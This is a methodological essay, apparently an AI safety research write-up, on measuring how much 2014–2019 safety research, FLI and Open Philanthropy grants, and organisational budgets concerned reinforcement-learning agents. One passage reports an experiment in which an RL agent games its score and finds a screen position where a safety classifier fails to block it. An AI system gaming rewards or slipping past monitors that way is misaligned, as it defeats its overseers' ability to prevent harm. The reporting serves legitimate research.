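Safety researchers published a lot of their work as posts. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's list and collected the field's writing up to that year. They found 707 relevant preprints and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum alone, and used software to sort the texts into five groups by similarity. Work on agents that act in an environment and are typically trained by RL mostly appeared as preprints, while work on theoretical foundations mostly appeared on the forum. Adding posts to a list will therefore usually lower the RL share.

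The group on agents contains 567 texts, but this is not a count of RL safety research. The group includes texts from after 2019, and its two most frequent authors are the robotics researchers Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. The random sample of 50 includes one paper that Levine co-wrote and another that Abbeel co-wrote, and Riedel and Deibel rejected both as not about safety. So the group may include a fair amount of general robotics research.

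Riedel and Deibel point out that a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and they describe their own selection of posts as haphazard. Of the 358 web items in the database, 161 came from three forums. Three of the four technical posts in the table (11, 43 and 49) belong to Shah's series on value learning. Counting the series as one work reduces the nine technical items to seven and raises the RL share from 22% to 29%. Reporting papers and posts separately is simplest, but if a single figure is necessary, a series should count once.

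### Work that nobody published

Some research never appeared on any list. In November 2018, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", and its *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall. MIRI's researchers still posted some theoretical work, and its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) links to several new posts on decision theory. But apart from posts, the only MIRI work that Riedel and Deibel list under 2020 consists of preprints from several years earlier.

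MIRI had been the largest technical group at the end of 2016, and little of its public work concerned RL agents. Because MIRI had unpublished projects, RL probably made up a larger share of published safety research in 2019 than of all safety research done that year. Outsiders can't tell how much larger, because the unpublished projects may have differed from the public ones. Staff counts and budgets cover the unpublished work but don't show what it was about.

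### Choices to fix before counting

A coder should write down these choices before looking at any totals:

1. **Membership.** State whether motive, topic or organisation decides, quote the rule in full, and give an example of a paper that only just qualifies and one that only just fails.
2. **Equal treatment.** Apply the same rule to DeepMind's robustness papers as to a university's.
3. **Scope.** Decide whether policy and forecasting belong in the denominator. For a claim about technical researchers, they don't.
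4. **Source.** Name the list, the date of the copy and the part of it that is close to complete.
5. **Period.** Fix the first and last year, and date each work by when it first became public.
6. **Versions.** Merge preprints, conference papers, journal articles and reposts of the same work.
7. **Posts.** Keep them separate from papers, and count a series as one work.
8. **Borderline entries.** List them by name and give the share with and without them.
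9. **Unpublished work.** Describe the result as a share of published research, and name any large group that had stopped publishing.

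## Counting grants: the Future of Life Institute rounds of 2015 and 2018

Grants are easier to count than papers because every award has an abstract and a dollar amount, and the funder publishes the full list of winners. FLI ran two competitions for AI safety research in this period, one in 2015 and a smaller one in 2018. Both lists are short enough to code by hand with the five questions used for the ten test papers.

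### The 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* lists 37 awards: 32 research projects, one policy centre, and four grants for conferences or education. The awards add up to $6,704,830, of which the research projects received $4,756,023. FLI's own totals differ: the annual report gives $7.1 million, the July 2015 press release (*$11M AI safety research program launched*) about $7 million, and the programme's web page (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*) $6.5 million. The highest figure may be the money available rather than the money awarded, since Elon Musk's $6 million for the round and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 come to about $7.2 million. The choice of total has little effect on the shares, as grants worth $600,000 make up 9.2% of $6.5 million and 8.5% of $7.1 million. The sum of the listed awards is the best denominator because readers can check it.

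Coding the grants in this round requires both web pages. The programme page gives abstracts without names and omits three projects, led by Andre Platzer, Heather Roff and Francesca Rossi. The press release gives all the names and includes those three projects, but it links to only some of the other technical abstracts.

The table shows the result for each of the 37 awards. An empty cell means no. "Disputed" means the award counts as a no, but a careful coder could disagree. The "technical" column excludes law, economics, ethics, forecasting, policy and outreach.

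| Investigator | Subject | Amount | Technical | Strict | Broad | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken | Proofs that inference software is correct | $100,813 | Yes | | | |
| Asaro | Legal liability for autonomous systems | $116,974 | | | | |
| Baum | Possible routes to superintelligence | $100,000 | | | | |
| Christiano | A system that predicts what its operator would do | $50,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
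| Conitzer | A system that makes moral judgements | $200,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Cotton-Barratt | Priorities for safety funding | $119,670 | | | | |
| Dietterich | Classifiers and RL agents in unforeseen situations | $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ermon | Methods of probabilistic inference | $250,000 | Yes | | | |
| Evans | Inferring preferences from imperfect choices | $227,212 | Yes | | Yes | |
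| Fallenstein | Idealised agents, including ones that accept correction | $250,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Grace | Forecasts of AI progress | $49,310 | | | | |
| Herd | A brain-like model of motivation | $98,400 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | |
| Kumar | Agents that reason about modifying themselves | $36,750 | Yes | | | |
| Li | Image classifiers | $121,642 | Yes | | | |
| Liang | Machine learning in unfamiliar conditions | $255,160 | Yes | | | |
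| Ouyang | Software that writes programs from examples | $99,750 | Yes | | | |
| Parkes | Groups of learning and planning agents | $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platzer | Verification of cars, aircraft and robots | $200,000 | Yes | | | |
| Roff | Human control of weapons | $136,918 | | | | |
| Rossi | Ethical limits on joint human and machine decisions | $275,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Rubinstein | Attacks on machine learning | $98,532 | Yes | | | |
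| Russell | Machines that infer human values | $342,727 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Selman | Forecasts based on complexity theory | $24,950 | | | | |
| Sotala | Teaching machines human concepts | $20,000 | Yes | | | Yes |
| Steunebrink | Self-improving systems | $196,650 | Yes | | | |
| Veloso | Robots that explain their decisions | $200,000 | Yes | | | |
| Webb | Tax policy in an automated economy | $76,318 | | | | |
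| Weld | Planners and RL agents with ethical limits | $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weller | Agents that police other agents | $50,000 | Yes | | | |
| Wellman | Automated traders in financial markets | $200,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 | | | | |
| Ziebart | Prediction when conditions change | $134,247 | Yes | | | |
| Bostrom | Policy centre | $1,500,000 | | | | |
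| Wallach | Workshops on autonomous machines | $180,000 | | | | |
| Salamon | Reasoning workshop for AI students | $111,757 | | | | |
| Vardi | Summit on the future of work | $69,000 | | | | |
| Steinhardt | Summer school for gifted pupils | $88,050 | | | | |
| Total | | $6,704,830 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The 24 technical projects received $4,006,883. The next table gives each count as a share of all 37 awards, of the 32 research projects and of the 24 technical projects.

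| Count | Grants | Of 37 | Of 32 | Of 24 | Money | Of 37 | Of 32 | Of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 12.5% | $600,000 | 8.9% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Broad | 5 | 13.5% | 15.6% | 20.8% | $1,169,939 | 17.4% | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Keyword | 5 | 13.5% | 15.6% | 20.8% | $962,727 | 14.4% | 20.2% | 24.0% |

All of these figures are well below half. The strict count is a larger share of the money than of the grants because its three projects each received $200,000, while the average research project received $148,626. That doesn't show that research on RL agents was expensive, because seven of the 32 projects received exactly $200,000, which looks more like a standard amount chosen by the reviewers than seven identical budgets.

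### What the keyword search gets wrong

The broad and keyword counts each include five grants, but the two sets differ. Kaj Sotala planned to use deep learning to teach machines moral concepts, and to study how reinforcement learning affects the development of people's concepts and values. His grant is only in the keyword count because the reinforcement learning it mentions takes place in people. Owain Evans planned to infer people's preferences from their choices, even when they procrastinate or plan badly. This work belongs in the broad count, but the keyword count misses it because the abstract mentions only "MDP models", not "reinforcement learning".

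The two errors cancel in the number of grants, so both counts come to five and comparing those totals would not reveal the errors. In dollars, the keyword count falls $207,212 short of the broad count, because Sotala received $20,000 and Evans $227,212.

The search finds all three grants in the strict count, plus two that are not in it, Sotala's and Stuart Russell's. Russell's abstract contains the phrase only within "inverse reinforcement learning".

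The count also depends on which text is searched. The press release leaves out the technical abstracts of Russell and Thomas Dietterich, and their summaries for the general public don't contain the phrase. Searching the press release alone would therefore find only Weld, Parkes and Sotala, for a total of $420,000, or 6.3% of the round. Searching the programme page would find all five. That page lacks the abstracts of Platzer, Roff and Rossi, but none of those three contains the phrase, so the count doesn't change.

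### Disputed grants

All three grants in the strict count also cover other kinds of system. Dietterich proposed one set of algorithms for supervised learning, where a classifier may meet a kind of object it has never seen, and another for RL agents whose actions may have unforeseen side effects. Counting half of that grant as RL lowers the strict count to 2.5 grants and $500,000. Daniel Weld's abstract covers both planning algorithms and RL, but the title mentions only planning. David Parkes proposed to study groups of AI systems built through RL, but one of the two problems in the abstract is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The choice doesn't change which options are available next, so a bandit learner fails the second coding question. Counting half of each of the three grants lowers the strict count to 1.5 grants and $300,000,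 or 4.5% of the money awarded.

Seth Herd's project could raise the strict count. It tested a neural network model of human motivation in a simple environment to see whether the system's goals would drift as it learned. Neuroscientists often describe learning of this kind as RL, but the abstract doesn't explain how the system learns. Including it would bring the strict count to four of the 24 technical projects (16.7%), with 17.4% of their money.

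The other disputes affect only the broad count. In a technical abstract that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted as a separate file, Paul Christiano proposed a system that does what a human operator would have done if asked. Such a system has to predict the operator but does not have to work out what reward the operator is pursuing, so the broad count excludes his grant. There is also a good case for including it. Open Philanthropy grouped the project with those of Russell and Evans as different approaches to learning what humans value, and FLI's press release mentions three projects on learning human preferences, without naming them all.

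Benja Fallenstein's grant at MIRI included models of agents that have no incentive to resist correction. A coder could treat these as maximisers that act over several steps, which would satisfy the fifth question. But Fallenstein also planned to study cooperation between agents and to avoid the usual division between agent and environment, on which MDPs depend. Vincent Conitzer and Francesca Rossi both proposed to learn moral principles, which resembles inferring a reward if the principles are scores for possible actions. Michael Wellman's simulated traders presumably try to maximise profit over many trades, although the abstract doesn't specify the model.

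Counting all six disputed grants as RL raises the broad count to 11 grants and $2,243,339. That is 30% of the 37 awards and 33% of the money. Among the 24 technical projects, it is 46% of the grants and 56% of the money. The RL share of this round exceeds half only on the broad count, as a share of the money for technical projects, and only if at least four of the disputed grants count as RL, including the two largest, Fallenstein's and Rossi's.

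### How the 2015 winners were chosen

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and roughly one in eight succeeded. Open Philanthropy, which saw the applications, could not publish the rejected ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the RL share of the winners depends on how many people proposed RL projects and how much on how often reviewers accepted them. Three successful RL projects could have come from 24 proposals accepted at the average rate, or from 60 accepted at a much lower rate.

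FLI's call for proposals also limited what could win. It gave a rough expected split of the money: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. The 24 technical projects ended up receiving 60%. RL projects would have needed about 84% of that technical money to reach half of the whole round, so RL's share of all 37 awards is a poor measure of what technical researchers worked on.

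The grants were for researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions, so DeepMind's staff were not the competition's main audience. FLI also wanted to fund work that would not otherwise happen, and warned that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for government or corporate funding. Both conditions probably lowered the RL share, since companies were already paying for research on RL agents. The timing probably lowered it too, because first proposals were due on 1 March 2015, well before most of the period's best-remembered safety experiments on deep RL agents.

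Open Philanthropy's comment that deep learning was somewhat under-represented supports the same conclusion. The foundation mentioned the pressure to keep budgets small, and also that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the two stages of review, though it never discussed the reasons with those applicants. Deep learning is also a wider category than deep RL, and includes Fuxin Li's project on image classifiers.

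Individual reviewers also affected which projects won grants. In a later review of the grant, Open Philanthropy reported that Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers, had argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second stage. Ten went through, probably only because of his support, and four of them won grants. The foundation also estimated that about eight of the 37 winners would have fallen below the cut-off without its money, but it didn't name them. Without those eight, strict RL projects would have made up between zero and three of the remaining 29 (0% to 10%), depending on how many of the three were among the eight.

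### What the grants paid for

The programme page lists 43 publications from the first round. Only one, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper on the human-robot game, has "reinforcement learning" in its title. Titles alone are not enough to classify every publication, but they allow some comparisons with the proposals.

None of the listed papers traceable to the three strict grants seems to be about RL agents in the strict sense. A paper on private algorithms for multi-armed bandits matches the bandit problem in Parkes's abstract. A paper on detecting anomalies is by Siddiqui and colleagues, and the page elsewhere names Siddiqui as one of Dietterich's co-authors. Weld's only entry is a newspaper-style article for the website GeekWire. Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents, also listed, does pass the strict test, but no strict grant seems to have paid for it. Armstrong worked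 at the Future of Humanity Institute with Bostrom and Evans, so the money probably came from the grant for Bostrom's policy centre or the one for Evans's project on inferring preferences.

Another RL paper appeared too late for the list. *Trial without Error* (2017), which Evans co-wrote, acknowledges an FLI grant from the 2015 round, presumably the one for inferring preferences. In its experiments, a person watched deep RL agents learn to play Atari games and stepped in to block disastrous moves. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. It blocked every disaster in Pong and Space Invaders but was less successful in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. An early version of the classifier stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait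 in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier failed to recognise the danger.

Although the paper clearly belongs in the strict count, Evans's grant proposal does not. Counting the grant as RL because of this paper would raise the strict count for 2015 to four grants and $827,212, or 21% of the technical money. That would be a different measure, based on what the money eventually produced. To apply it fairly, a coder would have to trace the papers from all 37 awards, including those that moved away from RL.

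The list of 43 is only a selection, and it dates from around the end of the first year of grants that could last three. FLI told Open Philanthropy that the papers were peer-reviewed, but they include working papers and technical reports, one of which dates from 2013, two years before the awards. After the round, Open Philanthropy became more worried that some researchers had described existing work as safety research to win a grant. Many three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect to pay for one graduate student, so some awards may only have topped up research that was already under way. In such cases the abstract may be a poor guide to how the group spent its time.

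### The 2018 round

FLI's second competition was smaller and had a narrower subject. The Future of Life Institute's call, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), required proposals to concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, or to explain why the work was a necessary step towards making AGI safe. This time FLI expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and closely related fields. It received 181 applications for a total of $47 million and funded ten of them, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

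*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners' names and grant amounts, which total $2,000,036. The abstracts are on a separate page, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, where they appear without the winners' names.

| Investigator | Subject | Amount | Technical | Strict | Broad | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
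| Dafoe | Governance of AI | $276,000 | | | | |
| Ermon | Inferring the rewards of several interacting agents | $100,000 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Evans | Splitting hard reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 | Yes | | | |
| Han | Developers competing in an AI race | $224,747 | | | | |
| Hernandez-Orallo | Measures of how general an AI system is | $220,000 | Yes | | | Yes |
| Hutter | A mathematical theory of general agents | $276,000 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | |
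| Miller | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Sadigh | Inferring rewards from people's comparisons | $250,000 | Yes | | Yes | |
| Stone | Robots that learn from their teammates' feedback | $200,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Tenenbaum | Models of how people cooperate | $150,000 | Yes | | Disputed | |
| Total | | $2,000,036 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Of the ten grants, one passes the strict test (10% of the money), four pass the broad test (41%) and two contain the keyword (16%).

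The keyword search does much worse for the 2018 round than for 2015. It misses the only grant that meets the strict rule, and the two it finds do not meet that rule. The missed grant is Peter Stone's, which proposed to teach robots morality by having human teammates give negative feedback after a bad action. That is trial-and-error learning from a reward, but the abstract describes it only as a variant of TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an existing method. The two wrong matches are José Hernández-Orallo's grant, whose abstract names RL as one of about a dozen approaches to AI that the project would compare, and Stefano Ermon's, which is on IRL. Also searching for the abbreviation "RL" would have added a third wrong match, Evans's grant, whose abstract mentions "RL and IRL" only as approaches that may stop being safe once an agent becomes more capable than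 its overseers.

Marcus Hutter's project is the hardest to classify. The abstract describes a theory of ideal agents in terms of expected utility and sequential decisions, without mentioning rewards or RL. The strict count therefore excludes it, by the same rule that excluded Everitt and colleagues' work on self-modifying agents. But a month before FLI announced the award, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classified the ways in which RL agents can end up with the wrong goals and suggested remedies for each. Including the grant as a continuation of that work would raise the strict count from one grant to two and its share of the money from 10% to 24%.

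### Comparing the two rounds

The planned amount of non-technical work differed between the two calls, and only the first had separate categories for a centre and for conferences. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the technical projects, 24 from 2015 and eight from 2018. The eight 2018 projects received $1,499,289.

| Count | Grants, 2015 | Grants, 2018 | Money, 2015 | Money, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
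| Strict | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Broad | 20.8% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 55.1% |
| Keyword | 20.8% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 21.3% |

The strict share by number is identical in both rounds, but this may well be a coincidence. The 2018 round had only eight projects, so each classification changes its share by 12.5 percentage points, and including Hutter's grant would double the figure. The counts do support an upper limit of about 19% across both rounds, since four of the 32 technical projects are strict RL grants and including both Herd and Hutter would bring the total to six.

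The rise in the broad share is more striking, because it reaches half in 2018. Three of the four broad grants that year were for inferring rewards or for the theory of ideal agents, so the rise shows interest in the ideas around RL more than in RL agents themselves. The rise could also be due to chance. If the nine broad grants had been scattered at random among the 32 technical projects, the eight projects of 2018 would have included four or more of them about 13% of the time. Coding could also account for much of the rise. If a lenient coder had accepted all six disputed grants from 2015, that round's broad share would have been 46% of technical projects, close to the 50% for 2018.

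Even a larger and more certain rise would not show that the field's interests had changed, because FLI had changed what it asked for. It narrowed the 2018 competition because other funders had entered the field, many of them focused on shorter-term problems. A researcher testing the robustness of image classifiers in 2018 might have found those funders a better fit.

Two researchers won grants in both rounds. Ermon moved from probabilistic inference methods, which fall outside all three counts, to IRL. Evans moved from inferring preferences, which is in the broad count, to dividing up reasoning tasks, which is not. A coder who classified people instead of projects would have missed both changes.

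## Counting money that went to whole organisations

FLI paid for projects with abstracts, but most safety money went to organisations. In a budget table from early 2017, five organisations account for 73% of the spending on technical safety research in 2016. To include such money in an RL share, a coder needs two estimates for each organisation *i*. One is *s*ᵢ, the fraction of its budget *B*ᵢ that went to safety research, and the other is *f*ᵢ, the fraction of that research that studied RL agents. Then

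RL share = Σ *B*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*f*ᵢ ÷ Σ *B*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Labelling a whole organisation "RL" sets *f* to 1, and giving it any other label sets *f* to 0.

### A budget table for 2014 to 2017

The table is an unsigned spreadsheet of 45 programmes, 26 of them technical. Seb Farquhar almost certainly compiled it. Farquhar's post for AI Impacts summarises the same kind of data, and its technical totals are within $10,000 of the spreadsheet's in all four years.

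Farquhar included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out work on verification or transparency that people did for other reasons. He counted money in the year it was spent, and assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their grants in 2015, 37% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. For companies, he estimated how many full-time researchers worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000, which included overheads and computing.

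Each programme has one label for its subfield, and four have the label "Technical Deep RL". Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Label | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Technical Deep RL | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| DeepMind | Technical Deep RL | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Google Brain | Technical Deep RL | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | Technical Deep RL | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
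| MIRI's main budget | Logic | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 21 FLI projects | Various | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| All technical research | | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| Labelled "Technical Deep RL" | | 0 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Share with that label | | 0% | 30% | 35% | 46% |

The 21 FLI projects are the 24 technical winners of 2015, excluding those of Conitzer, Parkes and Wellman. The share labelled RL rises every year but stays below half.

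### Testing the amounts and the labels

Farquhar calls the 2017 figures "a very loose guess", and some of the earlier ones are not much firmer. The DeepMind row is a loose estimate based on one established researcher and three new hires. At $300,000 per researcher, the $1 million for 2016 would pay for more than three people for the full year, but most of the team joined at the end of it. If DeepMind had spent only as much as in 2015, the label's share for 2016 would be 26%. The note beside OpenAI's budget gives a guess of all of one person's time and half of another's, identified only as PC and DA (presumably Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei). OpenAI launched in December 2015, so $150,000 for that year, half the annual cost of a researcher, looks too high. Removing it lowers the 2015 share from 30% to 25%.

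The labels are as uncertain as the amounts. The Google Brain row represents about half a full-time researcher, including some of Chris Olah's time. Olah is known for interpretability research and co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, which meets none of the three counting rules. CHAI's programme appears in the spreadsheet as "IRL", which belongs in the broad count but not the strict one. Stuart Russell's FLI project on inferring human values is labelled "Technical", while the centre he founded to do similar work has the RL label.

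No FLI project has the RL label, although three pass the strict test. Dietterich's is under "Technical" and Weld's is under "Value loading". Parkes's project on learning agents is under AI strategy, so it is missing even from the technical total. The next table shows how these problems affect the 2017 share. The last two rows move Parkes, Wellman and Conitzer into technical research, to match the coding of the FLI grants.

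| Change to the 2017 figures | RL ($m) | Technical ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 5.67 | 46% |
| Google Brain is not RL | 2.45 | 5.67 | 43% |
| CHAI is not RL | 2.10 | 5.67 | 37% |
| Neither Google Brain nor CHAI is RL | 1.95 | 5.67 | 34% |
| Half of each of the four budgets is RL | 1.30 | 5.67 | 23% |
| Add the strict FLI grants (Dietterich, Parkes, Weld) | 2.78 | 5.85 | 48% |
| Add the broad FLI grants (the same three, Evans and Russell) | 2.96 | 5.85 | 51% |

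Only the last row exceeds half, and it assumes that the four organisations spent all their safety money on RL. The spreadsheet gives no evidence that half is the right fraction for any of them, but that row shows how sensitive the result is. If the same fraction *f* applied to all four, the share would be 46% multiplied by *f*.

The RL share depends on CHAI's budget as well as on whether its work counts as RL. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave the centre $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.11 million a year, which is more than twice Farquhar's forecast for 2017. If CHAI spent that much in 2017, the RL share rises from 46% to 51% when its work is counted as RL, and falls from 37% to 33% when it is not.

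High salaries also inflate the companies' share. In Farquhar's figures, a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI costs about ten times as much, and several key researchers had recently moved from nonprofits or universities to companies. If one of them had cost $30,000 in a programme without the RL label and then cost $300,000 at OpenAI, the move alone would raise the 2016 RL share from 35% to 40%, even if the researcher kept working on the same project.

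### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made several of the period's largest safety grants, and its published records give their amounts and purposes. The table lists ten large technical grants but omits others, including the 2018 class of the foundation's fellowship for doctoral students. It also omits strategy grants, such as the $1,995,425 that Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Future of Humanity Institute. It leaves out the foundation's contribution to FLI's 2015 round because including it would count the same money twice. The strict verdicts are based on each grant's short statement of purpose, the nearest thing to an abstract.

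| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | General support | Unknown |
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launch of the centre | Unknown |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support | Unknown |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support | Unknown |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila) | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | Research on AI risks | Unknown |
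| AI Fellowship, 2019 class | May 2019 | $2,325,000 | Eight doctoral students | Unknown |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | Robots with badly specified objectives | Unknown |
| Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | Safety and alignment research | Unknown |
| Abbeel and Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | Classifiers, imitation learners and RL systems | One third |
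| Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | Robustness, value learning and combining preferences | No |
| Total | | $51,726,666 | | |

Three of the ten grants, making up 70% of the money, were general support, which an organisation can spend as it likes. Two others were almost as unrestricted. CHAI's grant came with four topics that the centre "may focus on", only one of which mentions IRL. The fellowship chose students for their ability and their interest in the long-term effects of AI, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). Together, these five grants make up 86% of the money.

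Grants to named researchers are not always easier to code. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley* (2017) describes a project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who planned to study how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave. The robots might well learn by RL, but the statement of purpose doesn't mention it, and the researchers were free to change their focus. Open Philanthropy (2017) assigned $1.6 million of Mila's funding to Yoshua Bengio's group and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Pineau and Precup are well known for RL research, but coding their part as RL for that reason would classify people instead of projects. Only the grant in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2018), which names three kinds of system, is counted as a fraction. Splitting it equally among the three puts RL's share at $381,667.

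Research does not always happen at the organisation that receives the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) records a grant of $403,890 to the initiative for core support and its work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy added $705,000 in 2019, partly for machine learning researchers the initiative had hired. A coder who labels grants by recipient could miss research done elsewhere.

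Counting grants by award date causes another problem, because the research can take place after the period ends. The table includes Jacob Steinhardt's three-year grant, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2019) dates to December 2019, so nearly all the research took place after 2019. It excludes a $1,333,333 grant to the nonprofit Ought, which Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates to January 2020.

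### One grant of $30 million

The OpenAI grant makes up 58% of the money in the table. In an earlier list, riceissa (2017), a copy of the foundation's grants saved on 12 August 2017, it makes up 69% of the $43,692,297 awarded for AI risk. (That copy lacks the Stanford grant dated May 2017, perhaps because the foundation had not yet published it.)

It isn't clear how much of the $30 million should count as funding for safety research. OpenAI first approached the foundation about money for safety research, but the foundation proposed general support instead. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance AI itself. The foundation expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work it funded, because its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee OpenAI's safety work.

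Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $450,000 a year on safety, or $1.35 million over the three years of the grant, which paid $10 million a year. The table shows the strict share under four ways of counting the grant. In each, the only other money that counts as RL is the $381,667 from Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar's grant.

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | RL money | Safety money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
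| All safety research, all on RL | $30,381,667 | $51,726,666 | 59% |
| All safety research, none on RL | $381,667 | $51,726,666 | 1% |
| $1.35 million for safety, all on RL | $1,731,667 | $23,076,666 | 8% |
| Left out | $381,667 | $21,726,666 | 2% |

How this one grant is coded can therefore move reinforcement learning's share of the money from almost nothing to a clear majority, but it changes the share of the ten grants by only ten percentage points. Reports of the share of Open Philanthropy's money should give the figure with and without this grant.

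### Reporting bounds

When the content of a grant is unknown, the coder can still work out the lowest and highest possible shares. Let *K* be the money known to have paid for RL research, *U* the money whose use is unknown, and *T* the total. The share must lie between

*K* ÷ *T* and (*K* + *U*) ÷ *T*

For the ten grants, *K* is $381,667, *U* is $49,470,666 and *T* is $51,726,666, so the strict share lies between 1% and 96%. Without OpenAI, it still lies between 2% and 91%. Using the midpoint of either range as an estimate would assume that half of the unknown money went to RL, and nothing in the grant descriptions supports that.

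Other evidence can narrow the range. Little of MIRI's public work concerned RL agents. Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI at $500,000 partly because it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other research directions, which also suggests that the work was not RL. If the 2017 and 2019 MIRI grants both count as not RL, the upper bound without OpenAI falls from 91% to 62%. The assumption is weaker for the 2019 grant, because MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by then. If only the 2017 grant counts as not RL, the upper bound is 74%.

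It is often more informative to calculate how much of the money whose RL share is unknown would have to go to RL for RL to reach half of the total. If we leave out OpenAI and count MIRI as not RL, RL would need 80% of the money that went to CHAI, Mila, the 2019 fellows, Levine and Dragan, and Percy Liang. CHAI received 43% of that money, and all four of its listed topics concerned human values. If half of CHAI's grant went to work other than RL, RL could not reach half of the nine grants' total, even if it received all the rest of that money.

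Farquhar's budgets give much tighter bounds, because they include only what he thought each company spent on safety. For 2016, the coder can count the three strict FLI grants as known RL, the budgets of DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and CHAI as unknown, and MIRI and the other FLI projects as not RL. With the FLI grants refiled as before, the strict share lies between 4% ($0.21 million of $4.86 million) and 38% ($1.86 million). RL would reach half of that year's technical spending only if those four budgets were 69% larger than Farquhar estimated and went entirely to research on RL agents.

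## Counting papers in the annual reviews and the Alignment Newsletter

Budgets seldom show what an organisation's researchers studied, which is why the bounds on RL's share of the money are so wide. A coder can classify most papers from their titles and descriptions. During this period, a writer using the pseudonym Larks reviewed each year's safety research for donors, and Rohin Shah summarised new work in the weekly Alignment Newsletter. Each source covers only the papers that one person found and thought worth mentioning.

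### How Larks chose what to review

Larks wrote in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* that the aim was to judge what each organisation had produced that year and compare it with its budget, somewhat as a securities analyst compares investments. The series began in 2016. In *Larks's Shortform*, Larks announced that it was ending after six years because the reviews took a lot of time, conflicts of interest had built up, and large donors were now funding the field much better.

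Larks wrote the annual reviews for donors, so their coverage depends on which organizations need donations. In 2016 OpenAI got one short paragraph and DeepMind had no section. In 2017 FHI asked to be left out, and CHAI got only a brief survey because it wasn't looking for money. In 2018 DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had their own sections, although Larks doubted that small donors could do much for them. DeepMind's team worked largely on RL agents, so adding it to the reviews would raise the measured RL share even if nobody in the field had changed topic.

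Larks also gave credit mainly for finished papers. When asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to results on its web forum, and Larks decided to wait until they appeared as papers. This practice probably raises the RL share, because theoretical work was more likely than work on RL agents to appear only as posts.

Larks also considered whether someone would have written a paper even without any concern about AI risk. MIRI's theoretical work did best on this test, and Larks thought MIRI's 2016 plan to do more machine learning was possibly a mistake, since mainstream researchers could do that work. The 2017 review deliberately leaves unnamed many papers that made present-day systems safer without addressing the larger problems. Larks feared that such work would speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. Some of these papers may have been about RL agents, but it is impossible to say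 how many without their titles.

### Sampling the reference lists

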